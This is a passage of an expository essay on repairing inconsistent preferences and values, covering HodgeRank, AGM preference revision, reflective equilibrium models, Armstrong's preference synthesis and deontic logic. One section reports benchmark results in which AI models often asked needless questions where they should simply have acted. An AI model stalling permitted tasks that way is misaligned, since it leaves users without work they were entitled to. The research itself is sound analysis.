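A cycle of four or more options can also show where the agent should make another comparison. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, each by 1, and has compared nothing else. HodgeRank scores all four equally, and we can't narrow the conflict down to any three of them. Now suppose the agent compares A with C and prefers A by 2. The preferences among A, B and C are consistent, because 1 + 1 = 2, so the conflict must lie among A, C and D. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* therefore separates the circular part of the preferences into conflicts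 within groups of three and conflicts that appear only in longer cycles.

HodgeRank is much faster than finding the fewest arrows to change. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of options, so twice as many options take about eight times as long. It also gives a single answer if we allow ties.

But HodgeRank can remove too much. If the pizza diner's three preferences are equally strong, it makes all the toppings equal, which is the complete indifference we wanted to avoid. It can even overturn a preference when there is no cycle. Suppose someone prefers A to B by 1, B to C by 10, and A to C by 1. They rank A first, but the strengths don't add up. The fitted utilities are 2/3 for A, 3 for B and −11/3 for C, so B moves to the top. If we trust the order of someone's preferences more than their stated strengths, we should repair the order first, then adjust only the strengths.

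The 2024 paper compares how well the two methods preserve the consistent parts of random preferences, ignoring the strength of each preference. With seven options, changing the fewest arrows preserved an average of 93% of these parts, and HodgeRank preserved 83%.

### Giving priority to a new preference

Sometimes an agent has a good reason to put one preference ahead of the others. Suppose someone ranks a steakhouse first, a noodle bar second and a vegetarian cafe third, and then decides for moral reasons to prefer the cafe to the steakhouse. In *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, Haret and Wallner (2021) ask what should happen to the rest of the ranking. They adapt AGM, a well-known theory of how to revise beliefs, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985.

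The old ranking has two direct comparisons, steakhouse over noodle bar and noodle bar over cafe. They can't both stay once the cafe is above the steakhouse, so the result depends on which one matters more to the person:

- If steakhouse over noodle bar matters more, the new ranking is cafe, steakhouse, noodle bar.
- If noodle bar over cafe matters more, it is noodle bar, cafe, steakhouse.
- If they matter equally, both go. The cafe is above the steakhouse and the noodle bar is unranked.

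For longer rankings, we start with the new preference and every old comparison that doesn't conflict with it. We then go through the remaining direct comparisons from most to least important, adding each one unless it would create a cycle. We add or leave out equally important comparisons together. If the old ranking also had a burger van in last place, the van would stay there, because it isn't part of the conflict.

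Haret and Wallner propose four postulates for a rational revision. In plain words, they require the following:

- The result accepts the new preference and has no cycles. Apart from the new preference, it contains only old direct comparisons and whatever follows by transitivity.
- The result keeps every old comparison that isn't involved in a conflict.
- If we revise by two new preferences together, the result contains nothing that we wouldn't get by revising by one of them and then adding the other.
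- If adding the other creates no cycle, the result also contains everything that we would get in this way.

The last two postulates make an agent's choices stable, so an agent that gives up one comparison to save another shouldn't do the opposite in the next revision. They apply only if the second new preference doesn't restrict which old comparisons the agent can keep together.

With that restriction, Haret and Wallner prove that a method satisfies the postulates exactly when it follows some ranking of the agent's direct comparisons by importance. The theorem resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's because it shows that a hidden ranking underlies a consistent pattern of choices. We could learn what matters most to people by watching which preferences they give up. But the postulates allow any order of importance, including arbitrary ones, such as keeping whatever was nearest the top of the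 old ranking. Someone who satisfies them revises their preferences coherently but may still keep the wrong ones.

Suppose we apply this method to the earlier cycle, treating C over A as the new preference and using strength as the measure of importance. We now have three different repairs of the same preferences:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Drop the weakest preference | A, then B, then C |
| HodgeRank | A, then B and C tied |
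| Give priority to C over A | C, then A, then B |

To decide which of these to use, we need to know why the person prefers C to A, since no further calculation can settle the choice. If the preference came from a passing mood, we should probably drop it, but if it was a considered moral commitment, we should probably keep it even though it is weak.

### When a request cannot be met

An agent's wants can also be consistent in principle when no available option satisfies them all. For example, a buyer may ask for a fairly new car that is cheap and uses little fuel, when the dealer has no such car. The buyer can keep the same preferences and only needs to change the request.

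In *AWARE-US*, Kurmaz (2026) argues that when a user's request is impossible, an AI assistant should relax the requirement that matters least to the user. To test this, Kurmaz wrote 122 impossible requests for cars and gave each imaginary buyer a short description of what they cared about. The assistant asked about the buyer's requirements, then chose one to relax. Kurmaz compared three ways of estimating each requirement's importance: scoring it as the buyer mentioned it, scoring all the requirements after the conversation, and comparing them in pairs.

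One of the alternatives worked like a solver, finding a conflict and changing something to remove it. This always led to a car, but no model relaxed the right requirement in more than 22% of cases. Scoring all the requirements after the conversation picked the right one in 23% to 66% of cases. The models were small, with eight or nine billion parameters, so larger ones might do better. The comparison still shows that the easiest requirement to change is often not the least important.

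The size of the change matters too. A buyer may care more about price than colour, but still prefer to pay $100 over budget than to accept another colour. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, therefore look for the cheapest change that the user permits. They also ask whether the assistant needs to change anything at all, and recommend one of three responses:

- If some action is acceptable however we fill in the missing preferences or goals, take it.
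- If every possibility can be satisfied but no single action suits them all, ask the question that would decide between them.
- If nothing satisfies the request, propose the cheapest permitted change.

For example, if a group hasn't said how it ranks two apartments, but a third is the best choice either way, the assistant should choose the third without asking.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the right kind of response on 92.6% of 4,320 such tasks. In 303 of its 321 failures, it should simply have acted. Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet should have done the same in 468 of its 551 failures. Unclear instructions caused some of these failures. In a related test with pairs of similar tasks, GPT-6 Astra handled both tasks correctly in 77% of pairs, and in 98% when the researchers spelled out what an answer had to contain.

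By the same reasoning, an agent may not need to choose among equally near repairs. Suppose the pizza diner prefers anchovies to all three toppings in the cycle. The 2024 paper proves that if an agent strictly prefers every option in one group to every option in another, each repair that changes the fewest arrows keeps those preferences. All such repairs therefore rank anchovies first, so the diner can choose anchovies without resolving the cycle.

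### Why lotteries are harder

Even two prizes give infinitely many lotteries, one for each probability of winning the first prize. If an agent's preferences are consistent, we can summarise them by the differences in utility between the prizes. The 2024 paper tries to represent inconsistent preferences in a similar way, with an arrow between each pair of prizes and a number for its strength.

Drawing arrows between prizes loses too much information. Suppose someone prefers a 75% chance of prize A, with B otherwise, to a 25% chance of A. They also prefer a 30% chance of A to a 70% chance. The first preference suggests that A is the better prize, and the second suggests that B is. Arrows in both directions would record this conflict, but they wouldn't show which lotteries the person prefers. Allais's choices cause the same problem. Recording a preference for every pair of lotteries would avoid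 it, but the list would be infinite and might follow no rule that a computer could store. The paper doesn't find a satisfactory method for repairing such preferences.

When the list of judgements is short, we can do better by returning to the inequalities that test them. In Allais's example, set the utility of nothing at 0 and that of $5 million at 1. Choosing A, the certain $1 million, over B requires $1 million to have a utility above 10/11, and choosing D over C requires it to be below 10/11. Giving up either judgement removes the contradiction, so there are again two equally small repairs. If both preferences are equally strong, the closest compromise is a utility of exactly 10/11, which makes the person indifferent in both choices.

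However, a small repair can have large effects. Setting the utility of $1 million also determines how the person should rank every other lottery over the same three prizes, including many they have never considered.

### When the options themselves change

An agent may need to repair its values because it has learned something about the world. De Blanc (*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, 2011) imagines an agent that has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, where its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model of physics in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer be well defined.

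de Blanc's worked example is simpler. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four locations, and it wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. Its old utility function has only four numbers, so which of the five locations should it want?

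To answer this, de Blanc's program looks for a way of translating locations between the two models, in both directions. Suppose we translate a location into the old model, work out there what a step to the right would do, and translate the result back. The answer should be as close as possible to what the new model predicts. The two models should also agree as closely as possible about what the agent will see. The best translation the program found was:

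| Location in the new model | Location in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The utility of a new location is the average utility of the old locations it might correspond to. The right-hand end therefore gets 1 and the other locations get 0, as we would expect. If the agent had valued the four old locations at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones would get about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

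This method always produces a utility function, so the translated goal can't be contradictory, though it may still be wrong. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also needs a utility function to start from.

If we have only a list of preferences, a better model of the world can make that list inconsistent. Suppose a diner prefers aubergine to onions, onions to pineapple, and pineapple to eggplant. These preferences form a consistent ranking until the diner learns that aubergine and eggplant are the same vegetable. When we merge the two options, the ranking becomes a cycle.

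Splitting an option can cause trouble too. In an example from niplav, someone prefers land animals to air animals and air animals to water animals. They then learn to classify animals as mammals, birds, fish and insects:

| Old category | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Land animals | 50% mammals, 50% insects |
| Air animals | 45% birds, 45% insects, 10% mammals |
| Water animals | 90% fish, 10% mammals |

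We can carry the old preferences over in proportion to these shares, but mammals now appear in all three categories. Preferring land animals to air animals favours horses over flies, and so mammals over insects, but preferring land animals to water animals favours ants over whales, and so insects over mammals. Suppose land animals were originally 1 better than air animals and 2 better than water animals, and air animals were 1 better than water animals. When we add up everything for and against, mammals are 0.03 better than insects and insects are 0.225 better than birds. Mammals should then be 0.255 better than birds, but the same calculation makes them only 0.18 better. The new strengths are inconsistent even though the old ones were consistent, so we have to repair them, perhaps with HodgeRank.

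People face similar problems with values that matter much more to them. Someone who wants to go on living may read Parfit's thought experiments about teleportation and people who divide in two, and no longer be sure what that means. They probably won't stop caring about going on living, but they will have to decide which of several possible futures they care about.

The result can also depend on when we make the repair. Suppose someone prefers a to b by 1, and then learns that b is a mixture of 60% c and 40% d. They now prefer a to c by 0.6 and a to d by 0.4. They have never compared c with d, but HodgeRank puts d 0.2 above c. Later they learn that a doesn't exist. If they had already made the repair, they still prefer d to c. If they had waited, they have no preferences left, because both involved a. The 2024 paper uses a similar example to prove that repairing preferences with HodgeRank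 after every change can give a different result from repairing them once at the end. Two agents who start with the same values and learn the same facts in the same order could therefore end up wanting different things if they make repairs at different times.

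## Which judgement should give way, and must any?

When a set of judgements is inconsistent, we could make whichever repair changes it least. That may be good enough for pizza toppings, but the smallest change to someone's moral views could remove the one judgement that was right. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives three claims that many people find plausible:

1. It is wrong to let a nearby child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
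2. It is permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
3. There is no morally important difference between the two cases.

Giving up any one of these claims restores consistency. Each option changes only one claim, so we can't choose between them by counting changes. But few people would think it as reasonable to give up the first claim as any of the others.

### Adjusting cases and principles to each other

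Many philosophers would handle this conflict by looking for reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's judgements and general principles support each other. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, trace the method to Nelson Goodman, who used it to justify rules of inference. We test rules against the particular inferences we accept, and inferences against the rules. When a rule and an inference clash, we change whichever we are more willing to give up. John Rawls named the method and used it to defend his theory of justice.

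Someone who starts with claims 1 and 2 might try the principle that we must prevent serious harm whenever we can do so with little sacrifice. This explains why they should save the nearby child, but it also implies that they should give up the suit for the distant one. They could instead try the principle that we are required to help only people near us. This fits both claims, but it also implies that they needn't press a button to save a child on another continent. If they think they should press it, they have to change the principle again or reconsider claim 2, and they continue revising until nothing needs to change.

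The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that Rawls allowed judgements at every level of generality, not only about particular cases, so claim 3 counts too. A judgement is something the person already holds, whereas a principle is a proposed summary of what they hold.

### A model that a computer can run

Critics have long complained that this description is too vague to follow. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, therefore turned it into a formal model. An agent in the model has commitments, which are the statements it accepts, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles. A fixed list of arguments determines which statements imply which others. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three measures, each with a maximum of 1:

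- Account: how closely the commitments match what the theory implies.
- Systematicity: how much the theory implies with how few principles.
- Faithfulness: how many of the agent's original commitments survive. Adding new ones costs nothing.

The total score is a weighted average, with weights in the main examples of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The agent first picks the theory that scores best with its current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats these steps until neither changes.

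One of the examples has seven statements, which we can call principles P and Q and judgements 1 to 5. P implies 1, 2 and 3 and rules out 4. Q implies 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 2. An agent starts by accepting Q, 1, 2 and 3, which is inconsistent because Q rules out 2. To compare the two obvious ways out, we can apply the paper's formulas. Faithfulness is 1 − (k/7)², where k is the number of original commitments that the agent has denied or dropped:

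| Result | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt P and reject Q | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Keep Q, reject 2 and drop 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.992 |

Adopting P is better because it preserves three of the four original commitments, while keeping Q preserves only two. The agent therefore gives up a general principle to keep its judgements about cases.

In another example, the agent starts with all five judgements and neither principle. The judgements don't contradict each other, but the agent still gives up two. It adopts either P, rejecting 4 and dropping 5, or Q, rejecting 2 and dropping 1. Both results score 0.992, and the computer chooses between them at random. Keeping all five judgements would require five separate principles and would score only 0.820. With these weights, then, an agent may have to give up consistent judgements for a simpler theory.

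Beisbart and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends and never lowers the score. It can end below the best possible score because the agent never changes its theory and its commitments at the same time. From 500 random starting points, it reached the best score 95% of the time. In 75% of those successes, the theory implied all of the agent's commitments and nothing else, which the researchers call a full equilibrium. When they varied the weights at random instead, these figures were 88% and 65%.

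The results depend on the weights, and nobody has shown which weights are correct. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) tested four versions of the model much more widely. Performance depended so heavily on the weights and the number of statements that the paper could draw no general conclusion about which version was best. The original model also treats all of an agent's starting commitments as equally firm. Real people are surer of some than of others, and this often decides what they give up. Most people, for example, are far more confident that they should save the drowning child than that the two cases are alike.

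### Different starting points, and bad ones

Two people who start with different judgements may reach different equilibria. In further simulations with the same model, researchers compared pairs of agents that had different random commitments but the same arguments. When each agent had exactly one reachable full equilibrium, the two agents ended up in the same one only about a quarter of the time. They did move closer together, though, with the share of pairs whose commitments could all be true together rising from 7% to 31%. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model and also found it surprisingly hard for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria.

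This matters less if we only want to make one person's values consistent. But a single person can also have several equilibria, like the agent who could adopt either P or Q. That person still needs some other reason to choose between them.

A more serious worry is that bad judgements can be perfectly coherent. Ellis and McBrayer (2019), in *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium*, call this the "garbage-in, garbage-out" objection. Reflective equilibrium seems to offer no principled reason for relying on some starting judgements and not others. In Beisbart and colleagues' model, an agent that starts with one vile principle and accepts everything it implies gets a perfect score without changing anything.

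Rawls tried to reduce this problem by starting only from considered judgements, which people make calmly and without standing to gain. That would exclude much of what a slaveholder thinks about slavery, but not a prejudice that someone holds calmly and doesn't gain from. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel used the model to test whether reflective equilibrium changes people's views enough, comparing it with simple strategies such as keeping one's commitments if they are consistent and otherwise dropping one at random. The model did significantly better only with certain weights, generally high ones for account and systematicity. A demand for simple, general principles can thus push people to revise their prejudices, but not a prejudice that is itself a simple, general principle.

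### Combining a person's preferences into one function

In reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts their own values. Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal someone's values, has proposed that an AI system could do much of the adjusting. The result would be a single utility function for the person at a particular time.

Armstrong begins with what he calls partial preferences. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, as the person pictures them, such as being rich instead of poor. Each has a strength. The system would find many of them by asking short hypothetical questions, because longer questioning could create preferences that the person didn't have before. It would then combine them in roughly three steps:

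1. Group similar partial preferences and extend each group to all possible situations. A fear of being mugged, for example, might become a general dislike of violence and theft.
2. Put the strengths on a common scale, so that they can be added together.
3. Adjust the weights using meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous.

Suppose someone wants to eat meat, with a weight of 3, and wants animals not to suffer, with a weight of 2. A steak satisfies only the first preference and scores 3, while a lentil stew satisfies only the second and scores 2. If the person also wants to be more compassionate, and this doubles the weight of the second preference, the stew scores 4 and beats the steak. Meat grown in a laboratory might satisfy both preferences and score 7. Armstrong thinks most conflicts have a compromise like this and that adding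 up the weights will find it.

The proposal depends on some large assumptions. It counts the comparisons in people's heads as their real preferences, which Armstrong acknowledges is a choice rather than a discovery. It also assumes that we can tell what a state of someone's brain refers to, and that the strengths of very different preferences can be measured on one scale. Meta-preferences must not refer to each other in a circle, or there would be no way to decide which to apply first. Each step can be carried out in many ways, and Armstrong hopes, but hasn't shown, that all the reasonable ones avoid disastrous results.

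Extending the preferences may be the hardest step. One critic pointed out that he values happy experiences but has no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. Without a way to tell, no amount of data about his preferences determines how to extend that value to unfamiliar kinds of minds. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet solve this, but saw it as part of the problem of working out what people's concepts refer to.

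Another commenter objected that once we have chosen a procedure, there are no "actual preferences" to check its result against. Armstrong replied that people have no *consistent* preferences, and the aim is a good approximation that covers their contradictions. That is a reasonable aim, but it means a person who rejects the result may not be mistaken.

### Why systematise at all?

Moral realists have a reason to look for consistent principles, because facts can't contradict each other. Carlsmith asks why anyone who denies moral facts should look for them. If no such facts make our judgements correct, we could do whatever seems right in each case. He discusses the blogger Scott Alexander, who responded to arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion by saying he wasn't sure he wanted to play "the philosophy game". If every set of principles led to a terrible conclusion, Alexander would keep the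 world of five billion very happy people.

Carlsmith considers two common reasons for systematising and finds both too weak. The first is that some people happen to like consistency. But this is only one preference among many, and it isn't clear why it should ever outweigh something like preventing suffering. The second is that inconsistent agents can lose money. Carlsmith thinks such losses are usually small, and anyone who breaks a preference cycle to avoid them has to give up a preference they really had. In a second essay, Carlsmith allows that versions of both reasons may still play some part.

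His own answer starts from the idea that ethics is a general form of deciding what to do. Someone who decides to buy the suit and also decides not to buy it will still do only one or the other. In the same way, nobody can always give everyone equal consideration and also be especially helpful to their friends. Being inconsistent doesn't add any options, though people who say they don't mind it sometimes talk as if it let them keep everything they wanted.

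A preference cycle is different, because a person really can choose A over B, B over C and C over A. But Carlsmith expects cycles to cause trouble elsewhere. Say someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes and grapes to apples. They can choose between two lotteries, each with two equally likely prizes:

- Lottery 1: apples or pears
- Lottery 2: oranges or grapes

Suppose an agent prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. Lottery 1 gives an even chance of apples or pears, and lottery 2 gives an even chance of oranges or grapes. Lottery 1 has the better prize in both pairs if we match apples with oranges and pears with grapes, but lottery 2 does if we match apples with grapes and pears with oranges. If it is always right to choose a lottery whose prizes are better when matched like this, the agent should choose each lottery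 over the other, which is impossible. The agent could keep the cycle by rejecting that principle, but would then be giving up something else that seemed obvious.

People therefore end up settling their conflicts whenever they act. Carlsmith doesn't want to leave this to bargaining between the parts of a person, because that can be a way of asking something else what to do instead of deciding for yourself. On this view, the reason to think systematically is to make the decision your own. This seems a good reason to examine conflicts that affect what you will do, but a weaker reason to settle conflicts about cases you will never face.

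### Changing an answer only to match another

Even when there is good reason to resolve a conflict, people can do it too quickly. In *You're allowed to be inconsistent*, Nate Soares warns against "false consistency", silencing all but one of your conflicting thoughts just to be consistent. In his example, Carol is asked how long a homeless person should spend in prison for stealing $10,000 from a middle-class family, and she answers five years. When she is then asked about a banker who stole $10 million, she first thinks of about ten years, but she remembers her previous answer and says life.

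Carol's first thought, ten years for the banker, contradicts her earlier answer of five years for the other crime only if she also accepts a principle linking them, such as that sentences should be proportional to the amount stolen. By that principle, the banker would deserve 5,000 years. She may have had a good reason to reject that principle, or the comparison may show that five years was too harsh for the first crime. By changing her second answer immediately, she treats the first as correct only because it came first.

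Soares recommends treating an inconsistency as a warning sign and finding out what lies behind each of the conflicting judgements, even if one is only a feeling that is hard to put into words. If someone is already sure which action is right, he thinks they should take it and deal with their doubts afterwards. When they haven't had time to work through a conflict, he thinks it is fine to remain inconsistent for now.

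### Reasoning with the conflict in place

An agent who leaves a conflict unresolved still has to reason about everything else. This is impossible in standard deontic logic, because a single conflict makes every act obligatory. In the 1970s, Bas van Fraassen suggested a way to avoid this result, and John Horty later developed it using default logic, a logic for rules that have exceptions. The method lists the agent's oughts and finds every maximal consistent subset, which is a set of oughts that the agent could meet together, but no longer could if any other ought on the list were added.

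We can try this with Ada. Suppose that she has promised to go to both the circus and the committee meeting, and that she also ought to phone her mother that evening. There are two maximal consistent subsets:

- the circus and the phone call
- the meeting and the phone call

On the bold reading, Ada ought to do anything that follows from *at least one* subset. On the cautious reading, she ought to do only what follows from *every* subset:

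| Ought Ada to … | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| phone her mother? | Yes | Yes |
| go to the circus? | Yes | No |
| go to the meeting? | Yes | No |
| go to one or the other? | Yes | Yes |
| go to both? | No | No |
| burn down the circus tent? | No | No |

The bold reading suits people who believe in moral dilemmas. On this reading, as on Williams's view, Ada is obliged to do each thing but isn't obliged to do both. On the cautious reading, she has the disjunctive obligation that Zimmerman defends. She must do one or the other, so she can't stay at home and do neither. Neither reading settles where she should go on Friday afternoon. If the promise to her son matters more, we can add that priority to the list and discard the subset that violates it.

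This method also separates two arguments that were hard to tell apart. Smith ought to fight or do alternative service, and he ought not to fight. He can meet both requirements, so they belong to the same subset, and together they imply that he ought to do alternative service. The argument for arson combines "the circus or arson" with "not the circus", but the first follows only from the subset with the circus and the second only from the subset with the meeting, so we can't combine them.

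However, the results can depend on how we write the list. If Ada's diary had a single entry, "go to the circus and phone Mum", the two subsets would be that entry and the meeting. On the cautious reading, she would no longer definitely be obliged to phone her mother, although the phone call doesn't conflict with anything.

Other logicians keep the conflicting oughts and restrict the rules of inference instead. Lou Goble allows us to infer a second obligation from a first only if the first is explicitly permitted, meaning that there is no obligation against it. Ada's promise to the committee means that she ought not to go to the circus, so we can't infer from her obligation to go that she ought to do "the circus or arson". Strasser and colleagues point out that users of this system have to add the permissions by hand. Working out which ones are safe to add takes the kind of reasoning that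 the logic was supposed to do.

They therefore use an adaptive logic, in which each obligation is presumed free of conflict unless the list shows otherwise. This logic gives the same results as standard deontic logic when the list contains no conflicts, and a conflict restricts only the inferences that depend on it. Ada can reason normally about the phone call, and she can still conclude that she ought to go to one event or the other.

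### Wanting a painting and not wanting it

Preferences can lead to a similar explosion. A post on a web forum describes someone who wants a painting in their office and also wants not to have one there. The post adds a rule that seems reasonable, which is that if you prefer not having the painting, then it is not the case that you prefer having it. Ordinary logic then leads to an absurd conclusion:

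1. I prefer having the painting.
2. I prefer not having the painting.
3. It is not the case that I prefer having the painting. (From 2, by the rule.)
4. Either I prefer having the painting or I prefer burning down the office. (From 1.)
5. I prefer burning down the office. (From 3 and 4.)

A logic is paraconsistent if it prevents a contradiction from implying everything. The one in the post blocks the last step, disjunctive syllogism, which is the rule that "A or B" and "not A" together imply B. We normally use this rule when we know that at least one of two things is true but not which. Here, we accepted line 4 only because of line 1, so it makes little sense to use line 4 to find out what follows if line 1 is false.

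Disjunctive syllogism is still reliable when there is no contradiction. The post, following the philosopher Graham Priest, compares it to inferring that there are fewer ants than insects because ants are only one kind of insect, which works unless there are infinitely many of both. Similarly, someone with mixed feelings about a painting can still use disjunctive syllogism to choose lunch, as long as their preferences about lunch don't conflict.

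We may not need a new logic for this, though. If "I prefer having the painting" means that I feel drawn to having it, then the rule behind line 3 is doubtful, because people can feel drawn both ways. Without that rule there is no contradiction, and ordinary logic works. If it means that I would definitely choose the painting when forced to decide, the rule is sound, but lines 1 and 2 can't both be true. A paraconsistent logic is useful only if there is a third meaning on which both lines are true and the rule still holds.

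The logic also covers only preferences between having something and not having it. As a commenter pointed out, this leaves out comparisons between different things, such as a blue painting and a red one. Within these limits, the agent can conclude that it has each of the two conflicting preferences, and it can reason about matters unrelated to the painting, but it gets no guidance about whether to hang it. Until the agent decides, the wall stays bare, which satisfies one preference and goes against the other.
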